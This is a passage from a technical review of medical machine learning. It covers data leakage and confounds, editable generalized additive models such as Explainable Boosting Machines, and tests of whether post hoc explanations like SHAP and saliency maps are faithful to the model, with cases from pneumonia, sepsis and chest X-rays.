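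An AUC well above 0.5 is therefore weak evidence that a disease or trait leaves a visible sign in the body. Researchers who report such a surprising finding should first show how well the site, machine and year alone predict the same disease or trait. If this metadata predicts it as well as the image does, they have no evidence of a new biological sign. If the image does better, it may still contain cues that nobody recorded, so they also need to test the finding within each site.

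### Patients and images in both training and test data

A test score can also be too high because the model was trained on data from some of the test patients, a problem called leakage. *Near-duplicate contamination inflates brain MRI benchmark performance* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes five forms of leakage, and each needs its own check.

| Form of leakage | Check or remedy |
|---|---|
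| Identical images | Compare hashes, short codes computed from each file's contents |
| Near-copies, such as resized or mirrored images | Compare perceptual hashes, which are similar for images that look alike, and include flipped and rotated versions |
| Different images of one patient | Split the data by patient |
| Neighbouring slices of one scan | Keep each scan on one side of the split |
| Preprocessing based on the whole dataset | Calculate averages and select features from the training data only |

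Data leakage can greatly inflate a model's measured accuracy. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* (2025) cites an experiment by Yagis and colleagues in which accuracy was 94% when slices from the same brain could appear in both training and test data, but 66% when the same dataset was split by patient. Only 2 of the 44 studies in the review met all three of its criteria for credible results. In *An empirical comparison of deep CNN architectures for heart sound classification* (2026), several models scored 100% when the researchers did not remove duplicates.

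Public datasets often contain duplicate images because their creators assembled them from older collections. *Does the Quantum Layer Help?* (2026) found that 79% of the test images in a popular brain tumour dataset had a copy in the training data, usually mirrored or rotated. Grouping the images by patient reduced accuracy by 3.3 to 7.8 percentage points. Combining parts of a dataset can also cause leakage. Toufah and colleagues found that merging the two halves of CBIS-DDSM while keeping the official splits puts 31 patients in both the training and test data.

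Counting duplicates does not measure how much they inflate the score. Huang and colleagues measured the inflation by replacing some training images with near-copies of test images, without changing the size of the training set or its mix of tumour types. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.6 percentage points over five repetitions, and the share of meningiomas correctly identified rose by 7.5 points. But in *From benchmark to user* (2026), a study of oral health screening, 17% of test images had a near-copy in the training data, and excluding those images only changed the detection score from 0.771 to 0.772. The model did worse on the duplicated images than on the others, possibly because they were harder, and this could have hidden any benefit from training on their near-copies.

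Software cannot replace patient identifiers, so if a dataset has none, nobody can confirm that its training and test patients are different people. When Huang and colleagues tried their screening method on a dataset with known identities, it found only 5.8% of the pairs of slices that came from the same patient. It also produced false alarms, flagging 60% of test slices as having a near-duplicate in the training data even when the data were split strictly by patient.

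### What an audit can miss

An audit can only assess recorded attributes. Few datasets record whether an X-ray shows a chest drain, for example, so someone has to label such objects in the images before an audit can include them.

A dataset can also pass every planned check and fail a later one. CMMD has two parts, and 51% of the cases in the first are malignant, compared with 98% in the second. Toufah and colleagues therefore kept only the first part, which passed their checks on image dimensions and texture. They then tested the serial number in each patient's identifier and found that it predicted malignancy with an AUC of 0.99, because the dataset lists patients in long runs with the same diagnosis. An image model isn't given this number, but if the hospital numbered its patients by date, for instance, changes in equipment over time could make the same information available in the images.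 The researchers did not test whether anything in the images varies with the serial number.

G-AUDIT also scores attributes one at a time, so it can miss attributes that predict the label only in combination. A metadata-only model trained on all the attributes together can detect some of these.

A model may not use an attribute even if it scores high on both measures. Won and colleagues trained networks to detect tumours in breast MRI slices, selecting the training data so that one attribute matched the label perfectly. When that attribute was the scanner's magnet strength, accuracy was 99% on validation data with the same association but only 52–55% on test data without it. When it was the patient's ethnicity, test accuracy was 71–72%, compared with 77–79% for networks trained on a small random sample of patients. Both attributes had the maximum utility in training, but the networks relied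 far more on magnet strength. Developers therefore need to test whether the trained model relies on each attribute that the audit flags.

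## Building models whose every term can be read and edited

Developers who build a glass-box model can look up how it uses each attribute that the audit flagged. For records made up of named measurements, the main candidate is the generalized additive model, which Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced in the 1980s. It adds up one contribution per feature, and a person can graph, question and change each contribution.

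### One graph per feature

The model has the form

g(E[y]) = b₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

If the outcome y is 1 when the patient dies and 0 otherwise, its expected value E[y] is the probability of death, p. The function g converts p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), the scale on which the contributions add up. A risk of 50% is 0 in log-odds, and a risk of 10% is −2.197. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

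The baseline b₀ is the same for everyone. Each fⱼ is a graph showing how much feature j contributes at each of its possible values. Each pair term fᵢⱼ covers a selected combination of two features, such as age and cancer, and can be shown as a heat map. The model excludes combinations of three or more features because nobody could read them on a page.

Logistic regression is the special case in which every graph is a straight line. A straight line cannot show that both fever and a very low temperature are dangerous unless someone first divides temperature into ranges.

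### How an Explainable Boosting Machine fits the graphs

The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) is a modern way of fitting this kind of model. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, released it as part of Microsoft's open-source package of that name. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Start with every graph flat at zero.
2. Fit a very small decision tree to the errors that remain, using only the first feature. Add a small fraction of its output, 1% in the recommended settings, to that feature's graph.
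3. Do the same for the next feature, and keep cycling through all of them, for up to 5,000 passes.
4. Freeze these graphs. Rank all possible pairs of features by how well they account for the remaining errors (the residuals), and fit terms for the best few in the same way.
5. Repeat the procedure on different random samples of the training patients, which is called bagging, and average the resulting graphs. Their spread gives the error bars.

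The small steps matter when features overlap. If training took one large step on the first feature, that feature would absorb everything it shares with later ones, and the graphs would depend on the order of the columns.

Pair terms create an ambiguity, because part of age's effect could appear in the heat map for age and cancer instead of the graph for age, without changing any prediction. Van Ness, Bosschieter and colleagues (2023) explain in *Interpretable Survival Analysis for Heart Failure Risk Prediction* that a step called purification moves such effects back to the single-feature graphs.

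To make a prediction, the finished model looks up the patient's value on each graph, adds the resulting contributions to b₀ and converts the total to a probability. The list of contributions is the model's entire calculation, so no separate explanation is needed.

### What the pneumonia graphs exposed

Caruana and colleagues tested an earlier version of this method in 2015. One of their two problems was predicting death among the 14,199 pneumonia patients from the 1990s project, using 46 features. The other was predicting readmission to hospital within 30 days. They measured these AUCs:

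| Model | Death from pneumonia | 30-day readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost (a boosting method) | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pair terms | 0.857 | 0.783 |

The pneumonia test set contained only about 470 deaths, so each AUC has a standard error of roughly 0.01. The additive models therefore performed at least as well as the others, but the exact ranking is uncertain.

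The pneumonia model had 56 terms, one for each of the 46 features and 10 for pairs of features chosen from 1,035 candidates. Its asthma graph showed the familiar pattern of lower risk. Two other graphs showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease and for those with a history of chest pain. The 1990s project had not noticed either of these patterns. Caruana and colleagues suspect they have the same cause as the asthma pattern.

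The heart-rate graph was high at both ends and strangely flat in the middle. The researchers found that no patients had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, and 91% had a zero, which the database used for both normal and missing results.

Age lowered the risk by a steady 0.27 up to about 50, and raised it by 0.35 at 86. The graph had small jumps at 67 and 86, and it dropped again after 100. The first jump might reflect retirement and a change of health insurance, and the second might mean that doctors treat patients over 85 differently, but either could be an artefact. The drop after 100 is probably chance, because few patients were that old and the error bars were wide enough to fit a flat line.

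Jumps at round numbers are worth looking for in any clinical model. In his slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana attributes almost all of them to human decisions or policies. Van Ness and colleagues found a likely example in their heart failure model, where risk dips slightly once body mass index passes 30. That is the threshold for obesity, when doctors often start advising patients to change their lifestyle.

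### Reading a model with 4,456 terms

The readmission model was much larger, with 3,956 features for each patient and 4,456 terms. The features included test results, summaries of doctors' notes and earlier admissions. Caruana and colleagues trained the model on 195,901 patients from 2011 and 2012 and tested it on 100,823 from 2013. Nobody could review a graph for every term, so they sorted the terms for one patient at a time, with the largest contributions first.

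One patient had a predicted risk of 93%. The top four terms counted hospital stays: 40 in total, 19 of them in the past year, 10 in the past six months and four in the past three. Another patient with a similar risk had received six drugs that suggested aggressive chemotherapy. Those six terms added 1.54 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds of readmission by about 4.7. (The paper says they triple the odds, which is too low.)

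These short lists are accurate but incomplete. The first patient's log-odds were about 4.95 above the average, and the six largest terms add up to only 1.49. The rest is the net effect of thousands of smaller terms. A doctor who read only the top six would know the main reasons but could not rule out a harmful pattern among the smaller terms.

### Working an edit in log-odds

Because the model simply adds its terms, developers can change one without retraining the model. For an 86-year-old with asthma and pneumonia whose other terms cancel out, the model starts from a baseline of −2.197 and adds 0.35 for age and −0.30 for asthma. The asthma value is invented for this example.

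| Asthma term | Total log-odds | Predicted risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| −0.30, as learned | −2.197 + 0.35 − 0.30 = −2.147 | 10.5% |
| 0, after deletion | −2.197 + 0.35 = −1.847 | 13.6% |
| +0.30, redrawn | −2.197 + 0.35 + 0.30 = −1.547 | 17.6% |

The fitting procedure shifts every graph so that it averages zero over the training patients. If 10% of patients have asthma and their term is −0.30, everyone else's must be about +0.03. An editor who changes only the asthmatics' value to zero therefore leaves it slightly below the other patients' value. Deleting the whole term removes the difference between the two groups on this term.

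An asthma term of zero is probably still too low for an admission decision, because asthmatics treated at home are likely to face a higher risk that requires a positive term. But the data include no such patients, so developers cannot tell whether the term should be 0.1 or 1.0. Zero is a cautious placeholder that removes a known error without inventing a number. A team that wants a positive term has to estimate its size from other evidence, such as a study that includes outpatients.

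The test data cannot show whether the edit is right either. Asthmatics in the test set also received prompt care, so the edited model will overestimate their risk of death and look less well calibrated, even if the edit is right for the decision.

### Deleting a feature before or after training

In his slides, Caruana recommends leaving every potentially offending feature in the data, so that the model can become as biased as the data allow, and then editing the terms that turn out to be harmful. He advises against removing asthma from the data and retraining.

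When a model is trained without a feature, that feature's effect moves to whatever correlates with it. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) showed this in a simulation where sex was strongly correlated with working hours. Retraining without sex did not change the predictions, whereas removing the sex term after training removed its direct effect and kept the effect of hours. In an experiment with census data, *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) removed a proxy for marital status, and the retrained model used three other features together as a new proxy.

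Deleting a term after training is better, but it removes only the effect captured by that term. The pneumonia data also record wheezing and chronic lung disease. If asthmatics often have these conditions, the graphs for them may reflect part of the benefit of prompt care, so anyone who sets the asthma term to zero should check those graphs too.

### What a correct graph can still mislead about

The graphs show exactly how the model calculates. They are a less reliable guide to the disease.

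When features are correlated, the model can spread one effect over several of their graphs, so that each looks unimportant. Health records often contain such features, such as height, weight and body mass index, or the average and latest values of the same blood test. Van Ness and colleagues dealt with this by selecting 50 of their 1,590 features before training.

Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, compared several ways of fitting additive models to the same data and found that equally accurate models can produce contradictory graphs. They judged tree-based models the most trustworthy overall. Methods that used only a few features could miss patterns and treat rare groups of patients unfairly.

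The error bars do not include this disagreement between methods, and they may be too narrow even for the uncertainty they do include. Caruana and colleagues called theirs "pseudo-errorbars" because bagging is known to understate uncertainty. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (2026) modifies the boosting algorithm to give statistical inference for these models a stronger theoretical basis.

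No term is causal. If developers add or remove a feature and retrain, the other graphs change even though the patients are the same. Caruana and colleagues could see the jump at 86 in the graph, but they would need other data to tell whether it came from overfitting, an interaction, correlation with a recorded or unrecorded variable, or something real.

### Missing values on the graph

Some errors are easier to see on a graph than in the raw data. In *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023) returned to the heart-rate graph from the pneumonia data. The model subtracted 0.04 from the log-odds of death for patients whose heart rate was recorded as zero, most of whom had normal heart rates. It added 0.22 for recorded rates between 38 and 125, where it had no training patients. If a hospital entered every heart rate, the model would therefore overestimate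 the odds of death by about 30% for patients with normal heart rates. Chen and colleagues corrected this by lowering the graph between 38 and 125 to match its value at zero.

An edit cannot repair every such fault. In a dataset from intensive care, 60% of patients had no P/F ratio, a measure of how well the lungs pass oxygen to the blood. Doctors often skip the test when a patient's circulation looks good. Someone had filled the gaps with the average of the measured values, 323.6, although healthy lungs give a ratio near 1,000. The graph showed a sharp dip in risk at exactly that value. Patients whose measured ratio was 323 were seriously ill, but the model gave them the same low risk as the healthy patients whose missing values had been filled in. Any edit that raised the risk for one group would also raise it for the other, so the developers have to return to the data and give missing values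 their own code, such as −1.

Chen and colleagues also tried two more sophisticated ways of filling gaps, which estimate each missing value from the patient's other measurements, but neither helped. Both gave many of these probably healthy patients low P/F ratios, which distorted the graph over a range from 0 to 800 instead of at one point and made the damage harder to spot. For gaps filled with the average, the researchers built a detector that looks for unusual spikes at that value. It flagged 4 of the 13 continuous features in the dataset.

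Van Ness and colleagues also filled in missing values with the average. Their graph for creatinine, a kidney measure, has unexplained rises at 1.2 and 1.4, and it would be worth checking whether the average falls at either value.

If missing tests have a separate code, the model can still use the fact that a test is missing as a shortcut. But the code gets its own point on the graph, where a reviewer can see how much the model relies on it.

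### Who edits, and how

Changing a term used to require programming. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) introduced GAM Changer, which displays each term's graph in a web browser and lets a doctor flatten, smooth or delete part of it. The tool recalculates accuracy after each edit, shows which kinds of patient the edit affects, and keeps a history of the edits and the reasons for them.

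A physician on the team used it on a model that predicted which of 26,564 children should receive treatment for sepsis. The graph for temperature had several small dips at high fevers, with no physiological explanation. The physician removed the dips because a child whose temperature fell in one might not have triggered the alert. For breathing rate, the physician rejected a straight line because the graph had a plateau reflecting that moderately fast breathing often comes from asthma or bronchiolitis. The team instead made the smallest change that stopped the predicted risk from falling as breathing got faster.

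They also edited the pneumonia model, deleting the asthma term and raising the predicted risk for patients over 100 to that of slightly younger ones. The age edit affected 28 of the 5,000 patients they checked and changed two correct predictions into false alarms, so overall accuracy fell by 0.0004. Such a small drop shows that the edit didn't accidentally break the model, but it is little evidence of whether the edit was wise.

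Seven data scientists who already worked with additive models tried the tool on a loan model and liked it, though they disagreed about what to edit. One warned that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". The study measured usability, so the benefit to patients is an assumption until someone follows an edited model in a hospital. Wang and colleagues planned to do this with the edited sepsis model in a large hospital.

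Caruana's advice and these case studies suggest an order of work:

1. Train on all the raw features, with a separate code for missing values.
2. Compare the AUC with that of the best black box available. A large gap means the graphs are missing something.
3. Go through the graphs with a clinician. Mark protective illnesses, jumps at round numbers, spikes at the average and stretches with no patients.
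4. Train the same model on other years or another hospital and see which oddities persist.
5. Correct data errors in the data and retrain. Edit terms that reflect past treatment, and record where each new value came from.
6. Check the graphs of correlated features, and recalculate performance for the patients whose predictions changed.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued that developers should use readable models for high-stakes decisions wherever they can. She first considers faithfulness, or how well an explanation shows what the model used. An explanation that matched a black box completely could replace it. If the explanation matches only 90% of the time, it is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the user does not know which ones.

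An explanation can match a model's predictions and still give the wrong reason for them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a simple model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS was biased. But age and criminal history correlate with race, so the approximation could fit well even if COMPAS relied only on those two factors, without using race.

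She also argues that for structured data with meaningful features, black boxes are seldom much more accurate than interpretable models. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from reading the models, finding mistakes in the data and correcting them.

Rudin also offers a theory for why we should expect this. A finite dataset usually allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy, which she calls the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a readable model. But the readable model that developers find is also only one of many, so if she is right, we should expect contradictory graphs like those Chang and colleagues obtained.

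From this she derives two possible rules. The stricter one would forbid using a black box for certain decisions if an equally accurate readable model exists. The weaker one would require anyone who introduces a black box to report the performance of readable models on the same task.

The strict rule would affect current practice. *Real-world risk stratification for coronary heart disease* compared LASSO, a regression that drops weak features, with XGBoost, a widely used black box made of many trees, for one-year prediction of the disease. The developers found the two comparable but chose XGBoost, which had an AUC of 0.871 on later patients, because it handles curved relationships, interactions and missing values and because a post hoc method can explain its predictions. An EBM also handles curved relationships and pairwise interactions, can give missing values their own code, and needs no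 post hoc method.

### How much accuracy readability costs on tables

In one of the larger comparisons, on 363,398 patients, Van Ness and colleagues found that with 50 features the EBM reached an AUC of 0.834 and XGBoost 0.832. Smaller studies provide weaker evidence. In *Explainable Boosting Machine in Sepsis Prediction Using Platelet Metabolomics* (2026), an EBM had the highest AUC, 0.864, but the study had 39 participants and the confidence interval ran from 0.736 to 1. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025) lists benchmark AUCs on a standard heart disease dataset of 0.898 for the EBM, 0.895 for logistic regression and 0.851 for XGBoost. Their own EBM scored 0.887, and tuning it did not help.

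Readable models sometimes perform worse than less readable ones. *Multicenter machine learning prediction of postoperative heart failure in elderly patients*, also from 2026, reports an AUC of 0.92 for XGBoost at outside hospitals and 0.862 for logistic regression. But logistic regression is a weak representative of readable models because it can only fit straight lines.

XGBoost is no longer always the right model to compare an EBM against. TabPFN is a neural network pretrained on many other tables, so it can make predictions for a new one straight away. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), it averaged 0.854 across 49 datasets, against 0.828 for XGBoost. But XGBoost did better on two large intensive-care datasets in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), scoring 0.819 on MIMIC and 0.792 on eICU, against 0.792 and 0.759 for the newer TabPFN-3.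 Older claims that EBMs match the best black boxes predate the TabPFN models, so developers should compare an EBM with both XGBoost and TabPFN.

A harder objection is that a readable model can have too many terms for anyone to actually read. Rudin notes that people can keep only about seven things in mind at once, so she favours models with few terms. The pneumonia model has 56 graphs and the readmission model has 4,456 terms. Developers can cut the number, and in the heart failure study a 10-feature EBM still reached 0.823. But selecting features before training may hide a harmful pattern in the ones that remain. A few dozen graphs that a clinician has actually reviewed seem a better compromise than either extreme. Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022) did this in *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission* model, where clinicians inspected the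 risk function for each feature.

### Named concepts for images

Additive models need features that mean something on their own. A single pixel has no such meaning, and text loses much of its meaning when developers split it into separate words. The sepsis model represented each child's complaint as 83 keywords, and the keyword "fever" alone does not distinguish "fever" from "no fever".

For images, Rudin pointed to networks that compare parts of a new image with parts of training images, and reported that these networks were about as accurate as the black boxes they were based on. However, each network learns its own measure of similarity, which people cannot read directly.

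A concept bottleneck model instead uses one network to estimate a set of named findings from the image, and a simple formula then predicts the diagnosis from those findings alone. *Certified, Not Explained* (2026) describes such a model for lung CT scans. The model estimates six characteristics that radiologists had rated, then computes the malignancy score as a logistic function of the six probabilities. A radiologist can read the six weights, correct a wrong finding, and see the diagnosis change.

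The restriction often reduces accuracy, according to *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026). Some developers recover it by adding unnamed features that bypass the concepts, but this makes part of the prediction unreadable again. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* instead trains the readable part to imitate a black box. A bottleneck that copies a black box may also copy its shortcuts, as *AnyBottle* (2026) warns about its own method.

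A concept's score can also carry information about the image beyond that concept. If the first network outputs 0.73 for "irregular edge" instead of yes or no, training can encode the extra information in the decimals. *Certified, Not Explained* cites earlier work showing that this inflates accuracy and makes corrections by hand less reliable. On images from a different source, corrections also require specialised medical knowledge and do not consistently improve the diagnosis, according to *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2025).

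Someone also has to supply the concepts. *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026) notes that radiologists' time is expensive, that concepts generated without them often lack a clear clinical meaning, and that the learned links between concepts and diagnoses may be spurious. A reviewer can at least see those links and edit them like the terms of an additive model.

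The step from image to concept remains a black box. If a network has learned to output "collapsed lung" whenever it detects a chest drain, the formula that uses this concept will still look sensible, and reading it won't reveal the shortcut.

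## Explaining opaque models and what the explanations reveal

Developers need post hoc explanations to find out whether a network detects collapsed lungs or only chest drains. SHAP and LIME estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction, saliency maps mark regions of an image, TCAV tests for a named concept, and generative models produce an altered image that the network classifies differently. All of these methods simplify the network's calculation, so developers also have to test whether the explanations are faithful to it.

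### Dividing a prediction among a patient's findings

SHAP uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. In a clinical model, the members are the patient's findings, and the winnings are the difference between the patient's predicted risk and a baseline risk. SHAP adds the findings one at a time, measures how much each changes the prediction, and averages each finding's changes over every possible order.

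Suppose a model predicts a risk of 10% with neither of two findings, 20% with A alone, 14% with B alone and 30% with both. For a patient with both, the credits in percentage points are:

| Order | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 20 − 10 = 10 | 30 − 20 = 10 |
| B first, then A | 30 − 14 = 16 | 14 − 10 = 4 |
| Average | 13 | 7 |

The credits add up to 20 points, the full rise from 10% to 30%. A alone adds 10 points and B alone adds 4, so the other 6 appear only when a patient has both. SHAP splits those 6 points equally between A and B, and the credits don't show that the findings interact. An Explainable Boosting Machine could show the interaction as a pair term.

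With n features, the credit for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of the other features, and v(S) is the model's prediction using only the features in S. The 46 features in the pneumonia data form about 70 trillion sets, so software usually samples the sets or uses a faster method designed for one type of model.

A trained model needs a value for every feature, so when explanation software leaves some features out, it has to fill them in, often with values from other patients. When features are correlated, this can create impossible patients, such as a pregnant 80-year-old, and the credit each feature gets then depends partly on how the model scores those patients.

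LIME fits a small, readable linear model that approximates the black box for records similar to one patient's. It makes altered copies of the patient's record, runs the black box on them, and fits the linear model to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. For an image, it makes the copies by hiding different combinations of patches.

In the example above, LIME might give full weight to the actual patient, half weight to a copy with one finding removed and quarter weight to a copy with neither. The best-fitting formula then credits A with 14 points and B with 8, and predicts 29.3% for the patient instead of 30%. If every copy has equal weight, the credits are 13 and 7 again. Both sets of credits are valid, but they depend on the weights, which a report that gives only the credits leaves out.

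Both methods describe the model, not the disease. If a network had learned the asthma rule, they should show that asthma lowered the patient's predicted risk. A doctor could then object to the rule, but only after looking at the explanation for a patient with asthma.

### Marking regions of an image

SHAP and LIME suit tables better than images, which have no ready-made features, as Hinns and Martens (2025) point out in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*. For images, most developers use saliency maps, which are heatmaps meant to show which parts drove the prediction. Common types of saliency map calculate different things.

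| Method | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Input gradient | How much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly |
| SmoothGrad | The average gradient over many copies of the image with added noise |
| Integrated Gradients | The gradients added up along a path from a blank image to the real one, times each pixel's difference from the blank |
| Expected Gradients | The same, averaged over many real reference images instead of one blank |
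| Guided Backpropagation | The gradient, but without the negative signals at each step back through the network |
| Grad-CAM | The network's late internal feature maps, added together with more weight for those that raise the score of the chosen diagnosis |

A plain gradient can miss an important feature. If a chest drain has already pushed a network's predicted probability close to 1, making the drain slightly brighter hardly changes the output, so the gradient there is close to zero. Integrated Gradients avoids this problem by starting from a blank image, but that image is usually black, and black pixels in the X-ray then receive no credit. Air looks dark on an X-ray, so a black starting image could hide the dark area that marks a collapsed lung.

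Grad-CAM is coarse because late feature maps often have only a few cells in each direction. It can highlight the upper left of the chest but not trace the edge of a small nodule.

Even a precise heatmap shows only where the important pixels are. If it highlights the lung, the model might have used the lung's texture, its brightness or a tube across it. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* warns that confirmation bias can then lead people to overestimate how well the model works.

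### Testing concepts and generating altered images

TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) measures whether a model's score depends on a concept that the user chooses, such as a hospital tag:

1. Collect images that show the concept and images that don't.
2. Run them through the model and record its internal features at one layer.
3. Train a probe, a small model that uses these features to separate the two sets of images. In TCAV the probe is linear, so its weights define a direction.
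4. Take images of one diagnosis and check whether a small step in that direction raises the model's score for the diagnosis. The TCAV score is the share of images for which it does.

Other methods rank the training images by their influence on a prediction. They estimate how the model's error on a test image would change if each training image had more weight in training. If the most influential images for an X-ray with a hospital tag mostly have the same tag, the model may be using the tag.

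A counterfactual image is a real image altered so that the classifier's answer changes. It can show changes that a heatmap cannot, such as a shift in colour across the whole image. Older systems used generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network creates images and another tries to tell them from real ones. Newer systems often use diffusion models, which create an image by removing noise in steps. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models* introduces MoPaDi, a tool that uses diffusion to make counterfactual images of cancer slides.

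Generated images are useful only if they look real, because an artefact can change a classifier's output for reasons unrelated to disease. In the 2025 study *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging*, experts could not distinguish generated photographs of the retina from real ones, but they recognised generated cross-sectional scans more often than chance.

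Sparse autoencoders look for a model's concepts without anyone naming them first. If h is the list of internal features for one image, the autoencoder computes

z = ReLU(Wh + b) and ĥ = Vz + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W, V, b and c to make ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|zⱼ| small, so that ĥ stays close to h while most entries of z are zero. Usually z has far more entries than h, and ideally each entry of z corresponds to a single concept. Researchers name an entry by looking at the images that activate it most, and they have tried this on models for pathology slides and chest X-rays. An entry that responds to chest drains would show that the model represents drains. To find out whether the model's diagnoses depend on drains, researchers have to set that entry to zero and measure how the predictions change.

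### Testing whether a heatmap is faithful

A heatmap that covers a tumour looks convincing whether or not the model used the tumour. One simple check is to replace the model's trained weights with random numbers and draw the map again. A faithful map has to change, because randomizing the weights erases what the model learned. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, cite work from 2018 that found some saliency methods insensitive to the model's weights. Passing this check is necessary but not sufficient, because a map can change with the weights and still be wrong.

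Deletion and insertion tests measure how much the regions highlighted by a saliency map matter to the model's prediction. In a deletion test, the evaluator removes the most highlighted patches first and records the model's confidence after each step. If the map is faithful, confidence falls quickly and the area under the curve is small. An insertion test starts from an empty image and restores the most highlighted patches first, so a faithful map produces a large area under the curve.

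Evaluators have to put something in place of a deleted patch, and Poolpol and colleagues found that this choice affects the result. They tested seven saliency methods on a breast MRI classifier that sorts scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. The classifier is a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and uses attention weights to combine information from them. The researchers replaced patches with black, with white or with the lowest intensity in the scan. They also tried attention masking, which leaves the patch out of the transformer's calculation altogether. These are some of the areas under the deletion curve, where lower is better:

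| Replacement | Random order | Gradient Attention Rollout | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.346 | 0.347 | 0.358 |
| Lowest intensity | 0.476 | 0.327 | 0.323 | 0.388 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.342 | 0.332 | 0.383 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

Gradient Attention Rollout, which combines attention weights with gradients, ranks first with black patches, and Grad-CAM ranks first with white ones. But the differences are at most 0.010 and the confidence intervals overlap, so the change in ranking could be due to chance.

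The random column is stronger evidence. With black patches, deleting patches in random order does almost as well as following the best heatmap, and slightly better than following HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM. The black was far darker than anything in the real scans, so the classifier probably lost confidence because the image looked strange, regardless of which patches were removed. With attention masking, the best maps are clearly better than random. A developer who tested only with black patches might conclude that all the methods are useless, or choose one based on differences that are just noise.

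The comparison also depends on whether a map explains a single diagnosis. When the researchers averaged Grad-CAM's maps over all three classes, its score with attention masking worsened from 0.336 to 0.475. Methods that use attention weights alone cannot target one diagnosis, so comparing them with ordinary Grad-CAM, which can, puts them at a disadvantage.

The study used 116 test scans and a classifier with 57% accuracy. Low accuracy does not invalidate a faithfulness test, which measures what the model used rather than whether its predictions were correct. However, the ranking may differ for other models.

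### Comparing heatmaps with radiologists' outlines

Evaluators can also compare heatmaps with outlines drawn by experts. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021; journal version 2022) did this for seven saliency methods and ten kinds of finding in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines. Three others independently outlined the same findings, which showed how closely specialists agree.

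The researchers converted each heatmap into an outline, then divided the area it shared with the reference outline by the total area the two covered together. They also recorded a hit rate, the share of images in which the hottest pixel fell inside the reference outline.

Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but on average its overlap was about a quarter lower than the radiologists', and its hit rate was 29% lower. It did worst on findings that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared several times in one image. For lung lesions, its overlap was 76% lower than the radiologists'. But it was better than the radiologists at outlining consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, with an overlap 56% higher.

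The network accurately identified support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers (AUC 0.969), but the hottest pixel in the heat map fell on the device in only 36% of images.

Saporta and colleagues point out that a poor match between a heatmap and an expert's outline could come from the network or from the saliency method. If a network detects collapsed lungs by looking for chest drains, a faithful heatmap will highlight the drain and score badly. A method that highlights the lungs in every image could score fairly well without reflecting the network at all. Comparison with expert outlines therefore measures how plausible a heatmap is, and a mismatch is a reason to investigate.

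The same limitation applies when clinicians rate heatmaps. In *PulmoX-Net* (2026), clinicians reviewed 100 heatmaps from correctly classified chest X-rays and gave them an average plausibility score of 4.39 out of 5. In 9% of the maps, they also saw signs that the model had focused on artefacts. The high score shows that the maps matched what clinicians expected, but the network may have used something else in the same region.

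### How a team traced shortcuts in COVID-19 models

Post hoc methods have exposed shortcuts when researchers combined them with other tests. In 2020, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt a typical network to find out what it used to make its predictions (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021).

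The training data made shortcuts easy to learn. The 408 COVID-19-positive X-rays came from figures in scientific papers and from websites, and the 112,120 negative ones came from a single American hospital. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore predicted the label perfectly.

DeGrave and colleagues first tested the network on X-rays from Valencia, Spain, where it lost half its predictive performance. They then ruled out some explanations other than shortcuts. Simpler models lost just as much. The gap remained when the team counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it. Training on the Spanish data and testing on the original data produced a similar drop, even though the Spanish images with and without COVID-19 came from the same region.

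Next, the team drew saliency maps with Expected Gradients. Some highlighted the lungs, while others highlighted arrows, the letters that mark left and right, the corners of the image, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart.

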